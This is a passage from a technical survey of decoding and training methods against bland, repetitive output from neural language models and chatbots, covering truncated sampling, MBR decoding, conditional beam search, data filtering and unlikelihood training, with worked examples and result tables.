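| park | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| gym | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.11 |
| museum | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 others together | 0.05 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, which favours "cinema" and nearly eliminates the last row. Top-k and nucleus sampling remove that row completely, but they also remove "museum", a sensible answer.

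The last row is a small version of what Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail. In a real model, the tail consists of tens of thousands of tokens, each with a tiny probability that is often still too high. If every position had a 5% chance of a tail token, a reply of 20 tokens would contain at least one 64% of the time. An odd token also damages the text after it, because the decoder takes it as input. When GPT-2 continued a news item about stranded whales by untruncated sampling, it produced the word "umidauda", apparently as the name of a bird species.

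Nucleus sampling keeps fewer tokens when the probability is concentrated and more when it is spread out. If one token has a probability of 0.97, a nucleus with $p = 0.9$ contains only that token, while top-k with $k = 3$ also keeps two unlikely tokens and makes them slightly more probable by rescaling. If hundreds of tokens are reasonable, a small $k$ discards most of them and the text becomes bland, so no single value of $k$ suits both cases.

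### Testing the methods on GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 Large, which has 762 million parameters. They used each method to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens, continuing the openings of web pages that were not in the model's training data.

Their first comparison uses perplexity in an unusual way. They computed it for the generated text, under the model that wrote that text, and treated the value closest to that of human text as the best. They also counted passages that ended in a loop, defined as a phrase of two or more tokens occurring at least three times in a row.

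| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.66% | |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% | |
| Untruncated sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

A perplexity of 1.48 means that the tokens chosen by beam search had an average probability of about 0.68, compared with 0.08 for human text. Over just 20 tokens, the beam-search text becomes about $10^{18}$ times as probable. Untruncated sampling, by contrast, produces text that is less predictable than human writing.

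The last column gives the HUSE (Human Unified with Statistical Evaluation) score. Twenty annotators judged how typical each of 200 passages per method seemed. A classifier then distinguished human passages from generated ones using only these judgements and the probability the model gave each passage. A higher score means the classifier was less accurate. Text can score poorly because it is incoherent, which lowers the human judgements, or because it is too predictable, which raises its probability.

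Nucleus sampling's score of 0.97 belongs to a slightly different method from the one Holtzman and colleagues recommend. Top-k and nucleus sampling at first scored almost zero, although annotators favoured them, because truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero and human text often contains such tokens. To get usable scores, Holtzman and colleagues mixed 10% of the untruncated distribution back in. The results favour light truncation over heavy truncation or none. They don't clearly separate nucleus sampling from top-k with a large $k$, because its lead over top-k with $k = 640$ is small.

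Greedy and beam search have no HUSE scores, so the evidence against them here is their perplexity and looping, which show that their output is unlike human writing. But the passages are long continuations by a decoder-only model, and the loops probably make beam search look worse than it would on one-line replies.

### Why removing improbable tokens helps

Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, explain truncation mathematically. Let $P^*$ be the true next-token distribution and $P$ the model's estimate. Suppose the model never gives a token less than $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. All the tokens other than $v$ have a true total of $1 - P^*(v)$, so the model must give them at least $e^{-\delta}(1 - P^*(v))$. This limits what remains for $v$:

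$$P(v) \le 1 - e^{-\delta}\bigl(1 - P^*(v)\bigr) \le P^*(v) + 1 - e^{-\delta}.$$

If $v$ can never occur, then $P^*(v) = 0$ and the model's probability for it is at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$. A decoder that accepts only tokens above this threshold will never choose an impossible one.

If the model always gives a token at least 90% of its true probability, for instance, the threshold is 0.1. In the Saturday example, this threshold would keep "cinema", "beach" and "park" but drop "gym" and "museum", making the replies safer but somewhat less varied.

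Practical thresholds are usually much lower. One setting in their experiments has a threshold of at most 0.002, which the proof would cover only if the model never underestimated a token's probability by more than 0.2%. No current model is likely to be that accurate for every token. The theorem therefore shows how truncation can work, but it doesn't fully explain why the usual settings work.

Some of the model's errors arise because it computes tens of thousands of logits from a vector of only about a thousand numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. Finlayson and colleagues built a sampler that accounts for this limit and can reject a token while accepting a less probable one. In a pilot test on GPT-2, people preferred its text to that of ordinary threshold sampling by 43% to 38%, and by 48% to 47% at a stricter setting. These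 differences are small, and the method needs extra computation for some tokens.

### The mode in translation

In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) extend the argument to encoder-decoder models. MAP (maximum a posteriori) decoding is another name for searching for the mode. They trained systems to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, then drew 1,000 translations of each sentence by untruncated sampling.

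The models spread probability very thinly over possible translations. Together, all the different translations among 1,000 samples covered on average 7% to 9% of the probability for German and less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. The translation found by beam search appeared among the samples for just under half of the German test sentences and for fewer than 9% of the others. The empty translation, which earlier researchers had found to be the mode for many sentences, appeared in the samples for at most a third of the sentences in any test set, usually only once per sentence.

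Eikema and Aziz conclude that a bad mode is weak evidence about the model's quality, because the mode is a small part of what the model has learned. On text like the training data, sampled translations were close to human ones in length and word choice, while beam search usually produced translations that were too short. This is evidence that maximum-likelihood training is not to blame, at least for these faults.

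But a distribution can be right on average while individual samples are poor. On the German test sets, single samples scored 23.6 on METEOR, an automatic measure of similarity to a human translation, and beam search scored 37.1. Eikema and Aziz therefore do not recommend sending one random sample. They use minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws $S$ samples $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ and chooses the one that is most similar to the others on average:

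$$y_{\text{best}} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{h} \; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u\bigl(y^{(s)}, h\bigr).$$

Here $h$ ranges over the samples and $u$ measures similarity. If one sample is empty and 29 are reasonable translations, the empty one is not chosen because it resembles none of the others.

With 30 samples, this method scored 26.0 for Nepali and Sinhala, compared with 24.3 for beam search. For German, it scored 34.4, compared with 37.1 for beam search. METEOR served as both $u$ and the test metric, which gives the method some advantage.

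Minimum Bayes risk decoding still maximises a quantity, the expected value of $u$. Searching for the mode is the special case in which $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, which is a strange standard for a task with many good answers. Eikema and Aziz thus object to maximising probability but accept maximising a better quantity. For a chatbot, however, the reply most similar to the other samples might be generic, so their method, which they did not test on dialogue, could bring back blandness.

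### Spreading information evenly

Meister and colleagues relate dull text to the way people speak. The surprisal of a word is $-\log P(\text{word} \mid \text{what came before})$, so a predictable word has low surprisal and conveys little information. According to the uniform information density hypothesis in psycholinguistics, speakers spread information evenly and avoid words with very high or very low surprisal. On this account, text from beam search conveys too little information per word, while very improbable words convey too much.

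Locally typical sampling applies the idea at each step. It computes the entropy $H$ of the next-token distribution, which is the expected surprisal, and ranks tokens by how close their own surprisal is to it:

$$\bigl| -\log P(v \mid \text{context}) - H \bigr|.$$

It keeps the closest tokens until their total probability reaches a chosen value $\tau$, then rescales and samples.

In the Saturday example, the entropy is 1.87 with natural logarithms. "Park" has the closest surprisal to this, at 1.90, followed by "gym" at 2.30, "beach" at 1.39 and "cinema" at 0.92. With $\tau = 0.2$, the method keeps only "park" and "gym" and drops the two most probable tokens. With $\tau = 0.95$, it keeps all five named places, as nucleus sampling does with $p = 0.95$. When one word has nearly all the probability, the entropy is low and the method keeps that word.

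In three kinds of human text, the gap between a word's surprisal and the entropy was centred near zero, as the hypothesis predicts. The evidence that people prefer text from locally typical sampling is weaker. Five raters scored 200 stories per method, written by a version of GPT-2 trained further on stories. Every method averaged between 4.09 and 4.15 out of 5, with a standard error of 0.02, and human stories averaged 4.12. Untruncated sampling scored 4.13, which doesn't fit well with the claim that the tail makes text incoherent. Further training may have made the tail more reliable, or the ratings may have been too coarse to detect the problem. Locally typical sampling has a clearer advantage in repetition, which stayed near the human level for most values of $\tau$ but changed much more with $k$ and $p$.

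For news summaries, beam search had the highest rating, 4.35, compared with 4.32 for the best locally typical setting, a difference no larger than the standard errors. The uniform information density hypothesis can also justify beam search. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020), by Clara Meister, Ryan Cotterell and Tim Vieira, reports a strong relationship in translation between BLEU and the variance of surprisal. According to *On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (2023), their hypothesis is that a narrow beam often misses the mode but tends to return text that spreads information more evenly. Meister, Cotterell and Vieira also added explicit rewards for evenness to the score, which reduced the loss of quality from wider beams. Uniform information density therefore doesn't require sampling, and it is compatible with the view that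 the problem is the score rather than the search.

### Meena's sample-and-rank

*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, which introduced Meena, combines sampling with a limited form of maximisation. Its sample-and-rank method draws $N$ complete replies independently at a chosen temperature and sends the one with the highest probability. The standard settings were $N = 20$ and a temperature of 0.88. The paper argues that a model with low enough perplexity needs nothing more elaborate, because its replies still make sense when sampled at a fairly high temperature.

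The value of $N$ sets the balance between sampling and search. In the earlier example, "I don't know" had a probability of 0.02 and no other reply was as probable, so ranking chooses it whenever it appears among the samples. At a temperature of 1:

| Replies sampled | Chance of sending "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 33% |
| 400 | 99.97% |

With very large $N$, sample-and-rank becomes a search for the mode.

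The developers tested it on 1,477 short conversations. Five crowd workers marked whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the two percentages. The second question matters because a dummy chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70% of the time. It was never specific, so its SSA was 35%.

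Choosing from 20 samples raised SSA by about 10 percentage points over sending a single sample. With 400 samples, replies made sense less often than with 20, and there was little to gain in specificity. A moderate amount of ranking therefore helps, but too much makes replies less sensible. The example would instead suggest a loss mainly of specificity, because replies would become more generic. One possible reason for the difference is that Meena's most probable replies were often contradictions, like "I don't like the ocean, I love the ocean", rather than safe stock phrases.

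Truncating sampling to the 40 most probable tokens, at a temperature of 1.0 and still with 20 candidates, raised SSA from 72% to 74%.

These tests compare ways of sampling. The comparison with beam search consists of the replies to the question about the ocean, which are a vivid illustration but only one message. All ten sampled replies had lower scores than all ten beam-search replies, with a best score of −12.98 against a worst of −3.31. This agrees with the view that good replies are not the most probable ones. (The paper describes the scores as averages per token, but −12.98 is implausibly low for a model with a perplexity of 10.2, so the longer sampled replies may have lost points for length.)

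Even with sampling, Meena's later turns repeated earlier ones in about a third of conversations with the basic version. For example, Meena named Japan as somewhere it would love to go, then gave nearly the same answer when the user asked whether it was lying. The developers added a rule that discards candidates sharing a long sequence of words with an earlier turn, and SSA in live conversations rose from 74% to 79%.

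### Searching for the mode after excluding bad outputs

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, accept that modes are often bad, but argue that good text lies just beneath them. Suppose a task has $N$ equally likely good outputs, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of ten stock errors instead, such as an empty output. A perfectly trained model gives each good output a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/N$ and each error $\epsilon/10$, so an error becomes the mode when

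$$\epsilon > \frac{10}{N + 10}.$$

For a short sentence with 20 good translations, the most probable output is an error only if errors make up a third of the data. For a scientific abstract that could be written well in $2^{100}$ ways, a fraction of about $8 \times 10^{-30}$ is enough. Sampling would return an error only as often as errors occur in the data, but a search for the most probable output would return one every time.

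Another kind of noise harms sampling but not the mode. If each word of a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake, samples contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 contains none. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) The mode has no mistakes, because the correct spelling of each word is always more likely. Truncation protects sampling from this noise, and Yoshida and colleagues wanted an equivalent protection for search.

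They propose searching for the conditional mode, the most probable output among those with a desired property, such as a certain length. In a Chinese-English translation model, the exact mode was empty for 57.7% of sentences. One of these was a headline about a bombing in Thailand. Its most probable translation of exactly 12 tokens was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", which is good, although the empty output was about five times as probable. The conditional modes were nearly always fluent when the required length was sufficient, and no new kind of failure appeared. The exact search was too slow for outputs longer than 12 tokens.

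Conditional beam search is an approximation for longer outputs. Let $a$ stand for the desired property and $y_{1:t}$ for a partial output. Applying Bayes' theorem at every step and adding the results gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, X, a) = \log P(y_{1:t} \mid X) + \log P(a \mid y_{1:t}, X) - \log P(a \mid X).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the search can ignore it and rank candidates by the usual score plus the log-probability that the finished output will have the property. A classifier estimates that probability from the partial output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky's method has a similar form, with the message in place of the property.

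Yoshida and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-7B, a language model not trained to follow instructions. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred conditional beam search to ordinary beam search by 55.0% to 30.5%, with the rest tied. Even when ordinary beam search gave a non-empty answer, the conditional version scored higher on an automatic quality measure 59.9% of the time and lower 19% of the time, so the gain did not come only from avoiding empty answers.

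However, the classifier learned to recognise outputs that scored above a threshold on that same automatic measure, and 82% of its training examples fell below that threshold. The search therefore favoured unusually good answers as well as avoiding broken ones. *Making the Most of your Model*, Yoshida's dissertation (2023), uses narrower classifiers for completeness and irrelevance. The human test also had no sampling condition, so it shows that beam search can improve a great deal, but not that it can match sampling.

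A simpler way to exclude bad outputs is to remove improbable tokens before searching. Shaham and Levy (2021), in *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?*, kept only the nucleus at each step and then found the most probable output exactly. In English-French translation, this method scored 40.6 BLEU at its best setting, and beam search scored 40.8 at its best width. The two methods tied on news summaries. With a larger nucleus ($p = 0.9$), the exact method's translation score dropped to 27.8. Removing improbable tokens thus makes the most probable output usable in translation and summarisation, but finding it exactly is no better than using a narrow beam.

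Chatbots are a harder case because "I don't know" is a real human reply, not contamination in the data. It can be the mode even for a perfect model. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that a mode may have problems even without noise. A classifier could exclude generic replies as well as broken ones, but someone would have to decide what counts as generic. The chatbot would then choose replies partly by specificity, much as mutual-information decoding does.

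## The view that training is at fault, and its remedies in data and loss

A third group of researchers wants to change the network itself, rather than change the score or replace search with sampling. They argue that decoding only exposes probabilities that training got wrong, and that a better-trained model would write good replies even with beam search. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) object that sampling does not address the core issue, because "the model's underlying sequence probabilities are clearly not correct".

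Some researchers attribute dull replies to the training data, in which the same message gets many different replies and the same reply follows many different messages. Others attribute them to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, because they argue that maximum likelihood makes models over-confident and leads them to overuse common words. But even a perfectly trained model can have "I don't know" as its most probable reply, so dull output from beam search does not by itself show that training is at fault. Showing that requires evidence that the model's probabilities differ from how often people actually say things.

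### Dialogue compared with translation

Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, asked why the same kind of network is blander in conversation than in translation. They suggested that a sentence fixes the meaning of its translation, whereas a reply to "What are you going to do?" could be about lunch, films or sleep.

They tested the idea by making translation more like conversation. They took 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs and randomly shuffled the German sentences among a chosen fraction of the pairs, keeping the network and its settings the same. They also trained the same network design on 221,000 exchanges from films.

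| Text | BLEU | Length, % of human | Rarity of words | Entropy of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film replies, human | | 100 | 8.79 | 8.91 |
| Film replies, model | 1.84 | 81 | 8.08 | 7.92 |
| Translations, human | | 100 | 11.4 | 10.2 |
| Model, no shuffling | 27.2 | 99 | 11.1 | 9.98 |
| Model, 25% shuffled | 24.4 | 98 | 10.9 | 9.81 |
| Model, 50% shuffled | 21.1 | 97 | 10.8 | 9.66 |
| Model, 75% shuffled | 17.2 | 93 | 10.6 | 9.39 |
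| Model, 100% shuffled | 0.02 | 74 | 9.34 | 4.46 |

Rarity is the average negative log-probability of the words, based on their frequency in the training data. Entropy is higher when the output spreads more evenly over the vocabulary. With each increase in shuffling, the translations became shorter, used more common words and varied less, as Wei and colleagues had predicted.

Most of the change, however, comes between 75% and 100%. At 75%, a quarter of the pairs are still correct, and the wrong German sentences vary so much that none is as probable as the right translation. At 100%, the English gives no information about the German, so a search for the most probable output should return much the same sentence whatever the input, which would explain why entropy collapses.

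Split probability explains this result too. A network that has learned the shuffled pairs has learned its data correctly, so samples from it should be German sentences of roughly normal length, although Wei and colleagues did not test this. The experiment is good evidence that loosely matched data leads to short, common output under a search, but it doesn't show that training was at fault. The result also fits the earlier finding that chatbots with access to customer tips were less bland, since extra information leaves fewer plausible replies.

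### Filtering the data by entropy

If loosely matched pairs cause blandness, removing the worst of them should help. Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, measured how varied the replies to each message $s$ are in a dataset $D$:

$$H_{\text{tgt}}(s, D) = -\sum_{(s,t_i) \in D} p(t_i \mid s)\,\log_2 p(t_i \mid s).$$

Here $p(t_i \mid s)$ is the share of the message's occurrences that are followed by the reply $t_i$. A message that occurs four times with four different replies has an entropy of 2, and one that always gets the same reply has an entropy of 0. Swapping the roles gives the entropy of a reply, which is high for "I don't know" because it follows many different messages.

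They used DailyDialog, a collection of 90,000 utterances from everyday conversations, and set the entropy threshold at 1. Filtering out pairs with a high-entropy message removed 5.64% of the data, filtering out pairs with a high-entropy reply removed 6.98%, and applying both filters removed 12.2%. They trained a Transformer on each version and decoded with greedy search, which had scored better than beam search on every metric. The results below are for the unfiltered test set.

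| Metric | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length in words | 8.6 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| Rarity of words; of word pairs | 7.30; 12.2 | 7.19; 11.9 | 7.67; 12.7 |
| The same, totalled over the reply | 63.6; 93 | 66.4; 98 | 83.2; 121 |
| Divergence from human use of words; of word pairs (lower is better) | 0.330; 0.85 | 0.462; 1.08 | 0.286; 0.72 |
| Similarity in meaning to the human reply, three measures | 0.540; 0.497; 0.552 | 0.540; 0.495; 0.553 | 0.570; 0.507; 0.554 |
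| Similarity in meaning to the message | 0.538 | 0.538 | 0.584 |
| distinct-1 | 0.0290 | 0.0262 | 0.0266 |
| distinct-2 | 0.149 | 0.130 | 0.150 |
| BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 | 0.142; 0.135; 0.130; 0.119 | 0.139; 0.133; 0.128; 0.117 | 0.161; 0.159; 0.156; 0.146 |

Filtering by reply, which removed stock replies, improved 16 of the 17 metrics, all but distinct-1. Filtering by message, which removed messages with many possible replies, made 11 of the 17 worse. These results are awkward for the data branch, because the conjecture of Wei and colleagues concerns those messages.

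The filter may have missed most open-ended messages. Of the 72,000 different messages in the data, 60,000 appear with only one reply, so their entropy is zero however many replies they could have had. Csaky and colleagues tried to fix this by grouping utterances with similar meanings, but the groups were noisy and the results were no better.

The benefit was also smaller on rougher data. On Twitter conversations, filtering by reply lowered distinct-2 from 0.0062 to 0.0046. There were also no human judges, which matters because the metrics may reward memorisation. Most of them kept improving long after the loss on held-out conversations had started to rise, and a rising held-out loss usually means that a network is memorising its training data.

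### Testing whether "I don't know" outscores the real reply

Human ratings of filtered models came a year later, along with a more direct test of the problem. For each message in the training data, Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, compared the model's average log-probability per token for "I don't know." with its average for the actual reply. They expected a model to score a reply it had trained on higher than a stock phrase.

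They trained models on DailyDialog, with and without the entropy filter, first with standard settings and then with the best settings from a wide search. People rated replies from 1 to 5.

| Model | "I don't know" wins, training data | "I don't know" wins, test data | Fluency | Coherence | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all data | 71.5% | 87.8% | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Standard, filtered data | 62.1% | 84.5% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
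| Tuned, all data | 4.7% | 64.3% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Tuned, filtered data | 10.8% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

Filtering helped a little and made replies somewhat more interesting, but less fluent and coherent. Tuning helped far more on the training data, where it cut the share of messages for which the model scored "I don't know" above the real reply from 71.5% to under 5%. On new messages, however, that share was still nearly two thirds.

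A good part of the improvement is probably memorisation. The standard model used a dropout of 0.4, meaning that training randomly switched off 40% of the units in parts of the network, which makes memorising harder, while the best model used none. Some of the improvement did carry over to the test set, where METEOR rose from 12.7 to 17.8, though Csaky and colleagues point out that DailyDialog's training and test sets share many identical messages. When judges compared the standard and tuned models' replies, they split 36.3% to 36.5%, with the rest ties.

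Khayrallah and Sedoc consider it a fundamental fault, which developers should fix before decoding, when a model scores "I don't know" above the reply in the data. That is too strong, because even a model that has correctly learned the whole range of human replies may score a stock phrase above that particular reply. The test is a useful measure of how far generic replies dominate a model's ranking, but it doesn't distinguish a badly trained model from one that has learned a varied conversation well.

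### Over-confidence and frequency-weighted losses

Work on the loss function offers a different diagnosis. In *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?*, Jiang and de Rijke (2018) blame over-confidence, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens without good reason. They plotted the next-token probabilities for one message and found that the top probability rose as the reply went on, a "snowball effect" that ended in repeated or irrelevant words.

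They proposed adding a confidence penalty to the usual loss:

$$-\log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X) - \beta\, H\bigl(P(\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X)\bigr).$$

Subtracting the entropy $H$ rewards a model for being less certain, and $\beta$ sets the size of the reward. Label smoothing has a similar effect. It trains the model towards a target that gives most of the probability to the true token and shares the remainder among all the others. (The best model in the "I don't know" test used twice as much label smoothing as the standard one, but other settings changed too.)

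One plotted message is weak evidence, and the paper did not test the penalty. Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2019) tested it the next year in *Improving Neural Response Diversity with Frequency-Aware Cross-Entropy Loss*. They found that "i" opened 14% of the human replies in their film subtitles but 74% of their model's replies to new messages. They blamed an imbalance in the loss, since frequent tokens contribute more to the total.

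However, their model used greedy search. Suppose "i" has a 14% chance of opening the reply to any message and every other word has a smaller chance. Greedy search would then open every reply with "i", even if the model's probabilities were exactly right. A good model decoded greedily might therefore produce the jump from 14% to 74%.

Their remedy, called FACE, multiplies the loss for each token by a weight that is lower for common tokens:

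$$-w_{y_t} \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X), \qquad w_i = 1 - \frac{f_i}{\max_j f_j}.$$

In the version they preferred, $f_i$ is the frequency of token $i$ in the model's own replies. If the most common token makes up 10% of the output, its weight is 0, while a token at 5% gets 0.5 and one at 0.1% gets 0.99. They then rescaled the weights to average 1. They used this loss only to fine-tune a model already trained in the ordinary way, because training with it from the start gave no consistent benefit.

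If people use token $i$ with probability $P^*(i)$ at a given point, the weighted loss is lowest when the model's probability is proportional to $w_i P^*(i)$. The model's log-probability is then the human log-probability plus $\log w_i$, up to a constant, and the added term penalizes common words. FACE thus trains into the network a penalty close to the one MMI-antiLM applies during decoding. It moves the model's probabilities away from human frequencies, in the direction that offsets the bias of greedy search. With fixed weights, training to convergence would give the most common token a probability of zero, which may be one reason Jiang and colleagues found training less stable than with the ordinary loss.

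| Training or decoding | Film distinct-2 | Film BLEU | Twitter distinct-2 | Twitter BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 8.63% | 7.34 | 17.73% | 8.77 |
| Ordinary loss, extra fine-tuning | 14.16% | 7.61 | 17.54% | 8.82 |
| Confidence penalty | 15.59% | 7.27 | 18.15% | 8.84 |
| FACE | 20.47% | 8.03 | 24.18% | 8.33 |
| MMI-antiLM, ordinary loss | 10.68% | 7.83 | 18.21% | 6.51 |

Extra fine-tuning with the ordinary loss accounts for nearly half of FACE's gain in variety on films. The original confidence penalty added only about one percentage point beyond that fine-tuning, which is weak evidence that over-confidence is the main cause. A variant that adds the reciprocal of the entropy to the loss did better on films, at 18.59%. FACE added more than the original penalty, and people preferred its Twitter replies to the ordinary model's by 38.6% to 21.5%, judging relevance, interest and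 grammar together. Researchers later added FACE to the loss of other chatbots as an extra term, as in *Empathetic Dialogue Generation via Sensitive Emotion Recognition and Sensible Knowledge Selection* (2022).

### Unlikelihood training

Maximum likelihood raises the probability of the right token and lowers all the others only as a consequence. Unlikelihood training also names particular tokens to push down. At each position, the loss of Welleck and colleagues is

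$$-\log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - P(c \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\bigr).$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The set $C_t$ contains the unwanted tokens, which here are all the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the true next token. The second term grows quickly as the probability of an unwanted token approaches one, and $\alpha$ controls the strength of this term.

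Take the text "My brother has a dog and my sister has a", where the true next word is "cat". Suppose the model gives "dog" 0.6, "cat" 0.3 and "job" 0.1, and treat "dog" as the only unwanted word, with $\alpha = 1$. Training adjusts the logits. Write $p_{\text{neg}}$ for the probability of the unwanted word and $p_i$ for that of word $i$. Each logit changes in proportion to

- $1 - m\,p_i$ for the true word,
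- $-(1+\alpha)\,p_{\text{neg}}$ for the unwanted word,
- $-m\,p_i$ for any other word,

where $m = 1 - \alpha\,p_{\text{neg}}/(1-p_{\text{neg}})$. In the example, $m = 1 - 0.6/0.4 = -0.5$. The table compares one step of size 1 under each loss.

| Next word | Probability before | Change, maximum likelihood | Probability after | Change, unlikelihood | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.300 | +0.70 | 0.590 | +1.15 | 0.768 |
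| dog | 0.600 | −0.60 | 0.322 | −1.20 | 0.147 |
| job | 0.100 | −0.10 | 0.088 | +0.05 | 0.085 |

Both losses raise the probability of "cat", but unlikelihood raises it faster and pushes the repeated word down twice as hard. In *Straight to the Gradient*, Lin, Han and Joty (2021) argue that unlikelihood can lower the true token's probability when the unwanted token's probability exceeds $1/(1+\alpha)$. In the example, the unwanted token's probability is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, yet the probability of "cat" still rises. They consider the size of the gradient but overlook its direction. When $m$ is negative, the change to the true word's logit is always greater than 1.

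As a side effect, the loss penalises legitimate repetition. Suppose people would repeat "dog" half the time in a given context. With "dog" as the only unwanted word and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of one third. Like FACE, the method replaces human frequencies with deliberately biased ones.

A second version uses text the model generates. The model continues a text for 100 tokens by greedy search, the software finds every sequence that repeats an earlier one, and training lowers the probability of the tokens in those repeats. Welleck and colleagues needed only 1,500 such updates. They tested both versions on Wikipedia articles and measured the share of four-token sequences in a continuation that were duplicates.

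| Training | Repeats, greedy search | Repeats, beam width 10 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Unlikelihood on the training text | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Unlikelihood on the model's own text | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | |

The third row is the best argument for changing the loss. The model there has about the same perplexity as the ordinary model, yet beam search produces almost no repetition with it. Maximum likelihood training evidently leaves much about the most probable text undetermined. Loops are also much harder than blandness to explain as correct learning, even if repetition in the training data contributes to them.

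Crowdworkers preferred the combined method to ordinary training 82% of the time when both used beam search. They also preferred it 59% to 41% over the ordinary model with nucleus sampling, and 60% to 40% over n-gram blocking, which forbids repeated phrases during decoding, but these two differences were not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred it to nucleus sampling 83% of the time and to n-gram blocking 74% of the time.

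Perplexity can rise more in other tests. When Lin and colleagues tested the version that works on the training text, also on Wikipedia text, it raised perplexity from 13.2 to 16.1. Their alternative, ScaleGrad, multiplies the probabilities of words not yet used by a factor such as 0.2 during training and then rescales all the probabilities. To compensate, the model must learn to make new words up to five times as probable, relative to repeated ones, as they are in human text. ScaleGrad reduced repetition further and raised perplexity less, to 14.2.

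### Unlikelihood training in chatbots

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the method to encoder-decoder chatbots, using a model pretrained on 2.2 billion Reddit examples. They penalised phrases copied from the conversation and phrases repeated within a reply. On small talk between people with assigned personas, penalising both kinds of phrase reduced copying by 69% and repetition within replies by 89%. F1, which measures a reply's word overlap with the human one, fell from 0.199 to 0.193.

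Penalising one fault can make another worse. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, penalising only copying cut the share of copied phrases from 44.1% to 22.9%, but repetition within replies rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

They also penalised overused words. For each word $y$ in the model's replies, the strength of the penalty was

$$\beta(y) = p_{\text{model}}(y)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{model}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)},$$

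so it applies when the model uses a word more often than people do. To check the result, they divided the vocabulary into four classes that make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of human usage, from the commonest words to the rarest.

| Method | Commonest | Medium | Rare | Rarest | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | |
| Ordinary model, most probable words | 49.1% | 28.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% | 0.199 |
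| Unlikelihood, α = 100 | 43.0% | 33.5% | 16.3% | 7.1% | 0.190 |
| Unlikelihood, α = 1,000 | 39.9% | 33.9% | 18.8% | 7.3% | 0.174 |
| Ordinary model, nucleus p = 0.5 | 42.5% | 32.2% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 0.160 |
| Ordinary model, untruncated sampling | 39.4% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 10.1% | 0.141 |

Li, Roller and colleagues emphasise that unlikelihood training corrects the overuse of common words with less loss of F1 than sampling. But samples from the ordinary model, shown in the last row, match human word frequencies almost exactly, so the overuse came from choosing the most probable words rather than from maximum likelihood training. Unlikelihood training therefore adapts a model to greedy or beam search, which is a reasonable aim because the samples shared fewer words with the real replies. The strongest penalty raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4. People preferred the retrained chatbot as a partner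 for a long conversation, by a statistically significant margin.

The paper's better evidence of faulty probabilities concerns contradictions. Given a statement about a speaker, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 12.5 on sentences that contradicted it and 36.7 on neutral ones. When a neutral sentence was compared with a contradictory one, the neutral sentence had the lower perplexity only 18% of the time. People seldom contradict themselves so directly, and the contradictions probably had low perplexity because they reuse most of the statement's words. Unlikelihood training on contradictory examples raised their perplexity to 249, and the neutral sentence then had the lower perplexity 78% of the time. The method requires people to label contradictions first, and only a small part of its benefit concerns blandness, but it corrects an error that no change of score or sampling method would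 remove.

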